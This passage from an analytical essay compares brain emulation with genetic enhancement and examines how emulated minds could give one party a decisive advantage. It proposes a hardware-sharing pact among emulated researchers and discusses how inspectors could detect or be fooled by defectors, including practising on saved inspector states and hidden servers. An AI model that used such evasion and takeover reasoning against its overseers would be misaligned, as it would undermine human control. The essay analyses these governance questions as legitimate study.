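Benson-Tilsen expects the embryo route to work and emulation to be harder and riskier. A genetic method alters a normal human brain, which already works, whereas an emulation project has to reproduce every necessary process before it has a working mind, and then find out what would make that mind smarter. Genetics researchers can also learn from the natural variation in genomes and abilities among billions of people.

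His 50-point estimate starts with a cell whose polygenic score is ten standard deviations above average. If the score explains about a ninth of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is the square root of that, or a third. Ten standard deviations of score therefore become about 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, which is 50 points at 15 points per standard deviation. Choosing the best of 500 embryos raises the score by only about two standard deviations, so reaching ten would require a great many edits or a new technique such as iterated meiotic selection. In this technique, a laboratory would make cells recombine their chromosomes repeatedly, as the body does when it makes eggs and sperm, and keep the best cells each time.

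Nobody can yet do this with human cells and produce a healthy embryo. The cell's DNA would need the right chemical marks to control which genes are active, and Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck. The calculation also assumes that variants keep adding up far outside the normal human range. Even if they do, 3.3 standard deviations is less than half of his target.

His ranking might also look different if he considered the number of minds as well as their intelligence. Emulating an outstanding physicist would not raise anyone's IQ, but the emulation could be copied onto any suitable hardware. Each gene-edited person would need a separate pregnancy, childhood and education.

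### The sceptics

Some sceptics doubt that either route will work within the next few decades. They argue that emulation requires much finer scanning than anyone can do on a whole human brain, and that editing can repair a harmful mutation but cannot raise a normal IQ, since no single gene has a large enough effect. The argument about single genes is weak because many small effects can add up, but combining them requires hundreds of accurate edits, which nobody has demonstrated.

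In an essay quoted by *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge expects biological enhancement to take off "most likely in the closing decades of the 21st century". Smaller gains could come sooner. Ryan Beck discusses a Metaculus forecasting question on whether a genetic technique that raises IQ by ten points will be on sale by 2050, and considers embryo selection the most promising candidate. Under the model above, a ten-point gain would take about 21 embryos even if the score explained 25% of the variation in IQ.

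### When each route could produce a capable adult

For each route, the arrival date is the starting year plus the time needed to develop the method and the time the resulting person needs to grow up:

arrival = 2027 + development + growing up

An edited embryo would take about 21 years to become an adult, including one year for IVF and pregnancy, and several more to start a research career. An emulation of an adult would not need this time. The development times for editing below are illustrative assumptions, because the technical problems are unsolved and the law may not change. A development time of ten years would be about as long as CRISPR took to become an approved treatment for a much simpler problem.

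| Route | Development | Growing up | First capable adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a few embryos | None | 21 years | 2048 |
| A handful of edits per embryo | 10–20 years | 21 years | 2058–2068 |
| Hundreds of edits per embryo | 20–40 years | 21 years | 2068–2088 |
| Editing adult brains | 20–40 years | None | 2047–2067 |
| Emulation, on Schons's forecast | About 20–70 years | None | Late 2040s to 2090s |

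Editing adults avoids the wait for edited children to grow up, but it could easily take longer to develop than the table assumes. After each attempt, researchers would need months or years to see whether a volunteer was thinking better, and animal tests cannot show whether a treatment improves human reasoning.

The dates also refer to very different achievements. The adults of 2048 would have gained a few IQ points, while the first emulation might be only the generic brain that Schons expects.

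Children from edited embryos would take 21 years to grow up, so an embryo method has to be ready at least that long before emulation to produce adults first. If a useful emulation arrived in 2064, the median in Sandberg's 2014 model, clinics would have to create the edited embryos by 2043. If it arrived in 2048, they would have to begin by 2027, which is too soon for anything beyond embryo selection. Advanced AI would make the deadline harder to meet, since it could speed up research on both routes but not the children's growth. If AI made emulation possible in the 2030s, emulations would be running before any child edited from now on had grown up.

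Emulation's lag therefore depends on what one measures. Regulators approved the gene-editing therapy Casgevy in 2023, so if the first human emulation arrives between the late 2040s and the 2090s, it will come about 25 to 70 years later. AI could shorten that gap considerably. On the dates in the table, emulation could produce capable adults anywhere from 40 years before heavy gene editing does to 20 years after. No one can say how far emulation lags in raising intelligence, because no one knows how many edits an embryo can safely take or which changes would make an emulated brain think better.

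## How could emulated minds give someone a decisive advantage?

A single emulation would add only one worker, so someone seeking a decisive strategic advantage would need a great many emulations, or would need them to discover something rivals couldn't match. Robin Hanson expects emulations to spread through a competitive economy in which many parties survive, while Carl Shulman thinks they would make it easier for a single power to take over.

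### What an owner could do with copies

A company with one emulated chip designer could get a thousand more just by adding hardware. According to Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), this would start to matter once an emulation costs less to run than an expert costs to employ. A project could then copy its own engineers, and hardware would limit its research instead of the supply of talent. Running an emulation on current chips would cost around $40,000 an hour, far more than employing an expert.

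Copies would also be quick to replace. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an owner who deletes an outdated mind can immediately load the newest version onto the same hardware.

Running emulations faster would shorten research, but would add less than one might expect. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Hardware that runs one emulation at a hundred times human speed could then run a hundred at normal speed and produce the same number of hours of thought. The fast emulation is more useful only when the work can't be divided among copies. Hanson calls it a myth that fast emulations would greatly speed up economic growth.

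An owner could also restart an emulation at its best. People's output varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction, and they produce nothing while asleep. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment when it worked best. The owner would start a copy from that moment for every short task and delete it afterwards. For a longer job, the owner would save a new state once the copy had read the background material, then start a copy from that state for each subtask.

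Shulman thinks using short-lived copies might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson calls these copies "spurs" and puts the saving at a factor of two or three. Cutting out sleep and leisure should save about that much, since an emulation that works eight hours in 24 uses three times as much hardware per working hour as a copy that only works. But deleting the copy also deletes whatever it learned.

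Experiments on copies could keep raising output, whereas restarting workers raises it only once. A lab could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them all and use the best as the template for the next round. It could also change the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic differences. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but the lab could delete the failures and copy the rare success as often as it liked. If emulations are conscious, the lab could be experimenting on millions of people.

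Nobody knows how much improvement a lab could find this way. Hanson assumes that brains are too complicated to improve beyond a limited set of tweaks. If he is right, the gains would eventually run out and rivals could catch up.

### Hanson's emulation economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. An investor offers to make a copy of her and lend the copy money for its hardware. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, so its wages must cover the loan and some minimum standard of living. She can keep agreeing to new copies on these terms until contract lawyers earn no more than the lowest wage any uploaded lawyer would accept. Most uploads might refuse to be copied for so little, but a few willing ones would be enough to fill the profession.

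Suppose lawyers earn $200 an hour and the hardware for one emulation costs $50 an hour. Each copy brings in $150 an hour more than it costs, so investors keep paying for copies. The extra lawyers push wages down and demand for hardware pushes its price up, until little of the $150 profit is left. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once companies had scanned 1,000 people who could compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

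He calls all the copies of one person a "clan" and expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages. The economy might double every few weeks, because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. People could no longer live on wages, but those who owned shares or land would quickly become rich.

Hanson does not expect any one party to take over a world of emulated minds. In 1994 he saw no clear military consequences of uploading beyond the general danger of sudden change. An uploaded soldier with a backup needn't fear death, but the army still loses the body and the hardware. He also thought a violent uprising by uploads unlikely if they lived and traded among ordinary people. He compared this to short people, who could in principle kill all the tall people tonight but don't, because they have tall friends and know that another group, such as blond people,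 might be next.

However, the survival of many competitors is partly an assumption, because *The Age of Em* usually takes competitive markets and light regulation as given. Hanson's account also allows for considerable concentration. If scanning a brain costs much more than copying an emulation, or if hardware is already cheap when the first scans succeed, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs. The first cities to host emulations would also gain an advantage. Even with billions of workers competing for wages, a handful of owners could control the hardware.

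### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman also expects wages to fall, but he thinks the competition would favour superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for shared aims. Restarting workers at their peak and experimenting on copies could raise productivity, but both require deleting enormous numbers of copies, and a copy that cares mainly about its own survival would try to escape. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity lets a group outbid its rivals for the hardware they need to exist. Groups whose members accept deletion should therefore displace the others, unless regulation prevents it.

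Shulman thinks some people already have attitudes that would let them accept deletion. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard deleting a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening out. The survey didn't cover dying for a surviving copy of oneself, a difference Shulman acknowledges. Other people might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

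Members of a superorganism could also cooperate even where the law could not force them to. If an improved emulation copied itself without limit, it would drive its wage down to the cost of hardware, leaving nothing for further research. Patents might prevent this, but piracy would be extremely tempting when labour makes up most of businesses' costs. A group with stable shared aims could decide how many copies to make.

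The same qualities could make a state more dangerous. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for people who care about their own lives, but a superorganism might see it as little different from ordinary deletion, because it could replace its members as soon as it had built new hardware. If its economy doubled every month, it would recover from a 90% loss in a little over three months, provided enough factories survived. Hanson, however, thinks emulations would still fear war because of the destruction it causes.

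A government could also test one emulation thoroughly for loyalty, then staff its army, police and civil service with copies of it. It would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period, before the copy's opinions could change. There could be as many of these officials as there are other residents. Shulman notes that a state could use them to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to impose permanent totalitarianism. He expects emulations to make a singleton easier to form, either by conquest or by agreement between groups that inspect one another.

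In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that shared values help people to coordinate, but he thinks the benefits are smaller and the drawbacks greater than Shulman supposes. Successful organisations have often demanded strong loyalty from a team or a firm, but much less from a whole nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values tend to drift apart. Constantly restarting every copy from one saved state would prevent the drift, but it would discard what the copies had learned, because there may be no easy way to merge several minds into one. The emulation that is best on average across all tasks could be much worse at each of them than a specialist.

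Hanson thinks contracts could achieve most of the same gains. Before an emulation was copied, it could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other clans, so applying them within a clan would take little extra effort. He concludes that organisations might become somewhat larger than they are now but wouldn't grow to cover the world.

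This solution needs someone to enforce the contracts. One participant in a discussion of a similar scheme in *Superintelligence 18*, another instalment of the online study guide, pointed out that groups that put less of their wealth into work and competition would have to defend their wealth against groups that put in more. The threats could include hacking and political pressure as well as force. The participant added that a power strong enough to enforce any law would be a singleton. That goes too far as an objection to Hanson, since countries enforce contracts today without a world government, but it shows how much the solution depends on the balance of power between states.

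In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom partly answers Hanson's worry about variety. A superorganism could start with one versatile person and train copies in different fields, such as accounting and electrical engineering. The copies would then have different skills, though not different talents. He adds that a superorganism's advantage would be greatest where the law forbade deleting an emulation against its will, because other employers would have to keep paying for workers they no longer needed. If owners could delete any emulation, the advantage would shrink, although the superorganism's loyal workers would still need less supervision.

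Hanson's reply is fairly convincing for the economy as a whole, where learning and variety matter a lot. It is weaker for soldiers and police, because a government can value reliability in its guards far more than new ideas. *The Age of Em* says that strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations, partly because a ruler could put short-lived copies in positions of trust. So a superorganism seems more likely to help an existing government keep power than to take over the world economy by outcompeting others.

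### A second transition

Even if emulations led to a world of many powers, that world might not last. Bostrom describes a "second transition", in which a further breakthrough gives one of those powers a decisive advantage. The most obvious candidate for this breakthrough is self-improving AI, which emulated researchers might develop soon after they started work.

If two emulation projects succeed a few days apart, the gap might hardly matter during the first transition. Afterwards, both sides' researchers think much faster, so they can do much more work in the same few days. At a thousand times human speed, a three-day lead amounts to about eight years of thinking. At five times human speed, roughly the limit on current chips, it amounts to 15 days. Bostrom's scenario therefore depends heavily on much faster hardware or much simpler emulations.

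A decisive advantage also depends on secrecy. If spying and copying sped up as much as research did, the leader would be no further ahead in practice. Bostrom argues that a breakthrough has to be abrupt compared with the pace of everything else, so even a fast one might not be enough if everything were already changing quickly.

He suspects that leaders would be more willing to use a decisive advantage during a second transition. Superintelligent advisers could explain their options to them, and digital leaders could keep backups, which would make retaliation less frightening. Hanson thinks the opportunity is unlikely to arise. He expects the emulation economy to double many times before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. Even then, he doubts that such AI would suddenly take over from one small place.

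On current forecasts, AI will probably arrive before emulation, which would reverse Bostrom's order. By then, whoever controlled the best AI might already have a large lead, and emulations would be more likely to add to that lead than to create a new one.

### When does a lead grow?

A small model can show when a modest lead becomes a decisive one. Let H be the amount of hardware a party controls, and suppose it grows at the rate

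dH/dt = rHᵇ

where r is the same for everyone and b determines how growth depends on size. If b = 1, a party with twice the hardware adds twice as much in the same time, so everyone's share stays fixed. If b is greater than 1, a party with twice the hardware adds more than twice as much, and a small lead widens. If b is less than 1, smaller parties gradually catch up.

The table follows two parties that start with 55% and 45% of the hardware.

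| b | Leader's share at the start | When the leader has grown 10-fold | When the leader has grown 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% | 53% | 52% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 58% | 62% |
| 2 | 55% | 76% | 96% |

Fast growth alone therefore doesn't produce a winner. With b = 1, both parties could double every month indefinitely and remain at 55% and 45%. But if they started at the same size and one began doubling six months before the other, it would be 64 times as large by the time its rival began, and it would keep that lead. A head start of several doublings can be decisive even if shares stay stable once both parties are growing.

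Software is the most likely reason for b to exceed 1. An improvement that lets the same hardware run 10% more emulations adds 40 workers for a party with 400 and 400 workers for a party with 4,000. Both may have to do the same research to find it, so the larger party gets more for its money and can spend the gains on more hardware. A shortage of chips or electricity would lower b, and so would an alliance of smaller parties against the leader.

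*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* models the research itself. If s is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, h is the project's hardware and e(s) is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

According to the equation, ten times the hardware takes the project through the same stages ten times as fast. Whether progress speeds up or slows down along the way depends on e(s). If doubling the accumulated research more than doubles efficiency, each doubling of research takes less time than the last, and if it less than doubles efficiency, each takes longer. The equation therefore supports only part of Shulman's argument that progress would slow to a crawl with too little hardware but could explode with ten times as much. Nobody has measured e(s) for emulations, because no one has a human emulation to improve.

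A tenfold speedup could still decide a race unless the leader's improvements leaked. Suppose the leader's software doubles in efficiency every D months and rivals obtain each improvement L months later. The leader's software is then at most 2^(L/D) times as efficient as theirs. If efficiency doubled every month, a one-month lag would limit the advantage to a factor of two, but a six-month lag would allow a factor of 64. A party with 1% of the world's hardware and a 64-fold software advantage could do about 39% of all emulated work, which is probably more than any single rival but less than all of them combined.

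### Who would hold the power?

Since hardware matters so much, a small laboratory that made the first emulation might not keep control of it. Shulman expects governments to take over any project known to have a cheap method, then give it a large part of the country's server farms. A project that avoided attention could earn money by selling books, music and games online without revealing who had made them, or persuade a few billionaires to lend it computing time. He assumes emulations would already be cheap. At today's estimated requirements, 1% of the world's AI hardware would run only about 20. If distillation reduced the requirement to 15 chips each, the same hardware would run about 27,000.

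A brilliant emulated strategist could still be under someone else's control, with less freedom than any employee has today. Whoever controls its hardware can pause it, copy it or restart it from a time before it refused an order. Hanson warns that an upload who loses a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves.

Low wages would make it hard for emulations to escape this dependence, because they would have little left to buy their own hardware. According to *Superintelligence 17*, an earlier instalment of the study guide, owners of capital would receive all the income if human labour had cheap substitutes. Hanson instead expects the share of income paid as wages to rise. However, emulations would have to pay much of their wages to the owners of their hardware, so the two forecasts differ less than they seem to.

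Giving every emulation a vote might not help emulations much. A participant in the *Superintelligence 17* discussion noted that if anyone with money could create more voters, it would be hard to let everyone vote and almost everyone reproduce while still preventing people from buying elections. Hanson suggests weighting each emulation's vote by its speed. But if the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, whoever pays for the hardware could still buy votes.

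Emulations would have more power of their own if they owned hardware, or if their owner relied on them for security and couldn't check their loyalty. An army of identical copies might be especially risky for its commander. Unlike ordinary conspirators, the copies wouldn't have to find one another and build trust. They would share the same doubts from the start, and an argument that persuaded one to disobey might well persuade the rest.

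## Could emulated researchers share hardware so that nobody pulls ahead?

A small group of emulated researchers could probably stay equal for a while by running on one shared machine that they all watch. Sharing would remove their main reason to race, the fear that someone else will win. It would protect them much less against outsiders, or against a member who found better software and kept it secret.

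The argument for a hardware pool has five steps:

1. An emulation's power depends on its hardware, which limits how fast it thinks and how many copies of it can run.
2. The first emulations would be a few researchers who know one another.
3. Each would fear domination by another more than it wanted to dominate.
4. The researchers could divide the hardware and observe how everyone used it.
5. They could therefore agree on equal speeds, equal numbers of copies and simultaneous upgrades, so nobody would pull ahead.

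No one seems to have published the whole argument, so this section reconstructs it from a 1999 mailing-list debate, Shulman's paper on superorganisms and a 2025 proposal about AI.

### Where the idea comes from

The earliest known forerunner appeared on the Extropians list, where futurists debated uploading in the 1990s. When someone asked whom people should trust to upload first, den Otter (1999) answered "No-one of course" in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, and suggested that a small group pool its money and brainpower, then upload and become superintelligent at the same moment, giving everyone in the group an equal chance. Another list member had suggested screening candidates with lie detectors, but den Otter objected that these would mostly catch bad liars and miss the really dangerous people. In *Re: Posthumans in Nature*, den Otter (1999) said the aim was that nobody else should get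 a head start.

Den Otter called the plan "synchronized uploading" and added details in *Re: IA vs. AI* (den Otter, 1999). A security system would stop anyone from upgrading in secret, and AIs without consciousness would keep the members' upgrades synchronized. Den Otter thought the resulting superintelligences would be more likely to compromise than to fight. These messages describe the mutual distrust and the simultaneous upgrades, but they don't mention dividing hardware.

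*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries merge two of their most successful AI laboratories, both use the resulting models, and split the hardware that runs them roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib point out that having the world's best model is little help to a country with one ten-thousandth of its rival's hardware. An emulated researcher with less hardware than its rivals would be at the same disadvantage.

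### Would the researchers prefer to share?

Suppose an equal share is worth 0 to a researcher, dominating the others is worth V, and being dominated costs L. If a race ends with a single winner, a researcher whose chance of winning is p can expect

pV − (1 − p)L

Sharing is better whenever this is negative. With five evenly matched researchers, p is 1/5, so each should share unless the gain from winning is more than four times the harm from losing. The third premise is therefore stronger than necessary. Even people who would quite like to rule the others should prefer to share if they are no more likely to win than anyone else.

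The calculation changes once someone is ahead. If V and L are equal, anyone with a better than even chance of winning should race. If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, the chance must be above two thirds. The best time to sign an agreement is therefore before anyone knows who will be in front. Goldstein and Salib make the related point that a country falling behind in a race for military dominance has a strong incentive to attack while it still can.

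### Five researchers and fifty copies

If five researchers equally share enough hardware for 50 copies, each can run ten. If one of them then seizes enough hardware for ten more, taking an equal amount from each of the others, the defector can run 20 copies and each of the others can run 7.5.

The other researchers might not notice straight away. Each could still run ten copies at three quarters of their normal speed. An emulation's perceptions slow down along with its thoughts, so the copies wouldn't feel slow, but the outside world would seem to run a third faster. If the defector also controlled the clocks, the researchers would lose that clue too, so they would need clocks and meters outside the shared machine.

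Once the other four noticed the seizure, they could easily reverse it if they acted together and still had access to the controls. They have 30 copies between them, against the defector's 20. If any three of the five can control the machine, the four can shut down the extra copies within minutes, and the defector keeps only what those copies have already produced.

The defector's lead could become decisive if the other four parties failed to cooperate. In the growth model from the previous section, suppose larger parties grow slightly faster in proportion to their size (b = 1.2). Once the defector's hardware had grown tenfold, the defector would have 52% of all hardware if the others had each grown separately, but only 34% if they had combined.

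Better software could make the lead decisive much sooner. The defector's 20 copies produce as much as the others' 30 once its software is 1.5 times as efficient as theirs. If its efficiency doubles every month while theirs stays the same, this takes log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 months, or about 18 days. If theirs also improves, doubling every two months, it takes about 36 days. After that, the others could take back the hardware only if they could still physically switch it off.

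Assume that the defector wins everything if nobody notices for 18 days. If inspectors are equally likely to discover the theft on any day, and take T days on average, the chance of reaching day 18 unnoticed is

p = e^(−18/T)

A defector who is caught suffers a penalty P. Defection has a negative expected value when P is greater than Vp/(1 − p), the threshold shown in the last column of the table.

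| Average time to detection | Chance of reaching day 18 unnoticed | Penalty needed, compared with the value of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 6 days | 5% | 5% |
| 18 days | 37% | 58% |
| 60 days | 74% | 290% |

If detecting cheating takes two days, losing a few weeks of hardware might deter anyone. If it takes 60 days, the penalty has to be almost three times as bad as winning is good, and even the threat of deletion might not deter someone who expected to win. Harsh penalties also do more harm when the accusation is wrong. If an automatic check wrongly accuses each member on 1% of days, a group of five will see a false accusation about every 20 days.

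Fear can also undermine the agreement. If others could seize hardware and go unnoticed for weeks, even a researcher who only wants to be safe has a reason to seize it first. Quick detection removes this reason as well, because everyone can then wait for evidence before acting.

### How could they enforce equal shares?

Shulman proposes joint inspection teams for states whose governments consist of copies from different superorganisms. The states distrust each other but want to restrict dangerous technology. Their teams would work like this:

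1. Each member of the agreement contributes copies to the team.
2. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects the inspectors from tampering.
3. It looks for violations wherever the agreement applies, and all the members can see what its sensors show.
4. Each inspector has an independent way to alert the outside world.
5. Messages are public, and short enough to leave no room for hidden codes.
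6. The members regularly return the inspectors to a saved state, which erases any secrets they have learned.

The last two steps address the usual objection to inspections, that inspectors can also be spies. A state could let these inspectors see almost everything, because they could report a violation but not take home a description of the state's weapons.

The five researchers could form an inspection team with one copy of each. Running it continuously would use 10% of their hardware, while running it one day in ten would use 1%. Random inspections would be better than scheduled ones, which a cheater could prepare for.

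But a trick that fooled the inspectors once would probably fool them again after they were reset to the same saved state, and a host who obtained a copy of that state could practise on it thousands of times. The team should therefore run on sealed hardware that the host can't read. Members could also update the saved state after reviewing each inspection together, though the inspectors would then no longer forget everything.

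Inspectors would also have to examine the machines. A program could report ten copies while running twelve, so open-source code is not enough unless inspectors check that the chips run only that code. They would need to compare the chips and wiring with a published design, and electricity use with the reported work.

Splitting control of the keys among the members would make cheating harder. In a standard cryptographic method, the secret key is one point on a random curve, and each member holds a different point. If the curve is a parabola, any three points determine it, but two reveal nothing about the key. In a group of five, any three members could authorise a new copy or shut one down. The machine should combine their approvals without assembling the full key, since anyone who saw it could then act alone.

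The five members would have to choose how many approvals to require. If three are enough, three members could conspire to take the other two's hardware. Requiring four would prevent that, but then two conspirators could block their own punishment. If all five must agree, any defector can veto its own penalty. Three therefore seems best if the members worry more about obstruction by a minority, and four if they worry more about theft by a majority.

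Simultaneous upgrades are harder to arrange than equal hardware. In *Re: IA vs. AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave den Otter's plan a probability of zero. He was objecting to a hypothetical in which six million people upgraded while keeping their intelligence synchronised. Five people would be much easier to compare, but the same change could still help one mind more than another. Shulman expects some improvements to depend on peculiarities of the person they were developed on.

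The group could make up for this with hardware. If an upgrade doubled one researcher's productivity but didn't work on the others, the upgraded researcher could run 5.6 copies while each of the others ran 11.1. Everyone would then produce as much as 11.1 ordinary copies, 11% more than before. But a researcher who kept the upgrade secret and ran all ten copies would produce as much as 20. Members would therefore gain something by reporting an improvement, but much more by hiding it, unless inspectors were likely to find out.

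*Re: Will Gods be Lonely?* (Yudkowsky, 1999) also describes how emulations might modify themselves safely: two uploads take turns modifying suspended versions of each other while a third remains unmodified and supervises. Yudkowsky acknowledged that any of the three could probably seize power. He later offered den Otter to act as an un-upgraded judge who would keep everyone else advancing at the same pace, or to write an AI to do it. *Re: Uploads and betrayal* (den Otter, 1999) calls this an "elegant" compromise but objects that Yudkowsky could hide almost anything in the AI's source code, so the group would still have to trust him. Less trust would be needed if the judge had no hardware of its own and several members had to approve its decisions.

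### What can inspectors verify?

Research on AI treaties gives some idea of how well such inspections could work. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), examined which agreements countries could check if they did not trust each other. The table shows their conclusions about the kinds of agreement most relevant to a hardware pool.

| Kind of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
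|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules about what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules about AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling is the easiest because a joint institution normally gives members enough information to see that nobody is misusing what they contributed. Harack and colleagues mention the European Coal and Steel Community, in which countries pooled resources central to their security and prosperity. But sharing hardware also requires controlling what each member does with its share and checking that members aren't running emulations elsewhere, and those tasks belong in the third row.

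Under one scheme, countries would install purpose-built verification devices in data centres and create another data centre, which all sides had checked, to run computations without exposing anyone's secrets. The devices would collect evidence about what the chips were doing, and the jointly checked data centre could presumably analyse it. A country could then show that it was following the rules without handing over its software.

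Harack and colleagues focus on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. Specialised AI chips also greatly outperform other hardware, so a cheater would be at a large disadvantage without them. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that an agreement may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. They still expect verification of data-centre rules to be possible within a few years of serious effort.

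The researchers studied AI rather than emulations, but a full emulation would in some ways be easier to find. If each emulation needs about 20,000 H100s, ten extra emulations would need about 200,000. The chips alone would draw around 140 megawatts, at 700 watts each. Countries can already look for large computing and power facilities without the owner's cooperation. A full emulation would also be difficult to spread across distant sites, because light in an optical fibre travels only about 20 kilometres during each 0.1-millisecond step of a real-time emulation.

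Distillation could remove most of these advantages. If engineers compressed an emulation enough to run on 15 chips, ten copies would need 150 chips, which would fit in a room and draw about 105 kilowatts. Inspectors would have to account for small groups of chips all over the world. A slow emulation might also go undetected if it used ordinary computer memory, since emulations need a lot of memory but relatively little arithmetic. It would be less dangerous because it would get less done.

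On most forecasts, human emulations will arrive well after 2030, so governments would have time to develop the inspections. But they would probably need them earlier for AI. If governments had already built a good system for that, the five researchers could use it instead of designing their own.

### Who owns the machines?

The second premise looks doubtful once the group has to pay for hardware. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, 50 copies would need a million. Running each copy would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $17.5 billion a year for all 50. Five researchers couldn't pay for that themselves, so a company or government would probably own the machines and could override whatever they agreed.

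Whoever paid would also choose whom to scan. In another message from the March 1999 discussion, Yudkowsky predicted that the large organisation that first got the technology would pick someone known to be altruistic rather than den Otter. He added that if den Otter somehow became rich enough to do it alone, someone would get scared and "nuke his laboratories". The organisation might also scan only one person. All 50 copies would then start out as the same researcher, and a contract among five different people would have no obvious purpose.

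One reply is to make the agreement between the sponsors. Five governments could share a data centre, each controlling ten copies and holding one of the keys. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would work similarly. This would protect the sponsors from one another more than it protected the emulations, which would still depend on whoever controlled the power supply. The emulations would be safer if they also held some of the keys, and if the chips encrypted their minds so that the owner couldn't read them. The owner could still turn the machine off, but would find it harder to copy or alter anyone in secret.

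Sponsors may have less reason to sign than the researchers do. A sponsor that expects to win would give up its lead, and Shulman notes that a large enough economic or technological lead could let one power disarm the others. The scheme therefore works best among sponsors that are roughly even, or that can't tell who is ahead.

Members can see how the shared machine runs, but not what someone runs on private servers in a hidden building. The emulations might help expose them. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a work of fiction, an uploaded man lets anyone run copies of him, on the condition that each copy can contact at least one of several outside organisations. A copy without that contact has no incentive to cooperate. Real emulated researchers could adopt the same rule, so that a hidden copy would refuse to work.

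The owner of a hidden server might get round this by impersonating the outside organisation. The copy could ask for a digitally signed reply, which the owner couldn't forge without the organisation's secret key. But an owner who could edit the copy's memory could replace the information it used to check the signature. The rule would therefore make private servers less useful to an ordinary cheat, but might not stop one who could make such edits.

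### When equal hardware does not mean equal power

The first premise is only approximately true. A member with a secret fourfold improvement in efficiency could do as much with ten copies as the other four members could with their combined 40. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss this advantage because all five members would still have equal shares.

Hardware would still limit how quickly anyone could find such an improvement. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and some innovations help more as the amount of hardware grows. If emulation research works the same way, dividing hardware equally would slow secret research as well as limit the number of copies. It would not prevent a lucky discovery, or one made by thinking rather than running large experiments.

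Members could also agree to share improvements. Goldstein and Salib recognise that a country could promise to share its best model but secretly build a better one and keep it. They propose giving the joint laboratory enough talent and hardware to keep its own models the best in the world. A pool of emulated researchers could try the same approach by doing its most important work jointly, with copies of every member on each project. A member secretly developing something better would then have to outdo the whole group with a fraction of its resources.

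Sharing improvements is harder with edited minds than with ordinary software. A rival can use a copied AI model without much caring who made it, but an improved copy of one researcher would still have that researcher's loyalties. The others would want the method rather than the copy, and the method might not work on them. In that case, the group would have to compensate by reallocating hardware, or forbid the change.

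A ban on editing minds would be hard to enforce if inspectors couldn't tell an edited mind from one that had learned normally. They could save each member's state at regular intervals and look for changes that its experience didn't explain, but nobody yet knows the brain's learning rules well enough to do this. Until someone does, performance tests would be more practical. If one member's copies suddenly became much better at unfamiliar problems, the others could suspend upgrades and investigate.

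### Could the agreement outlast its signatories?

Even with equal hardware and honest reporting, the researchers might stop wanting the same things. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a forum post that defends emulation as a way to get trustworthy AI, predicts that an emulation will drift away from the person it came from unless it keeps studying the original. Ten copies of one researcher could also drift apart, so the agreement would have to specify which of them could vote or use that researcher's key. If the researchers ran at five times human speed, a one-year contract would have to hold through five years of changes in their views.

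Regularly resetting the researchers would erase their discoveries, so it might be better to save a copy of each one on the day they signed the agreement. When a serious dispute arose, the group would run these earlier copies for a few hours, show them the evidence and ask whether the agreement still served its purpose. Several of them would have to approve any decision. Their judgement might be out of date, and the current members could mislead them, so this would work better for preventing a seizure of power than for settling scientific disputes.

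Den Otter accepted that synchronisation couldn't last indefinitely and that it would eventually be "every upload for himself", unless most uploads chose to merge. An agreement could still be useful if it lasted long enough for the members to set up a more durable arrangement. It should have fixed renewal dates, and every member should keep its share of the hardware if renewal talks failed. Otherwise, the first member to leave could take advantage of the rest.

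### Outsiders, AI and the danger of a cartel

The five researchers may use only a small share of the world's AI hardware. Based on the forecast in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, fifty full emulations would use about 2.5% of it at the end of 2026. Sharing hardware equally among the five would do little to constrain someone outside their agreement who controlled much of the other 97.5%.

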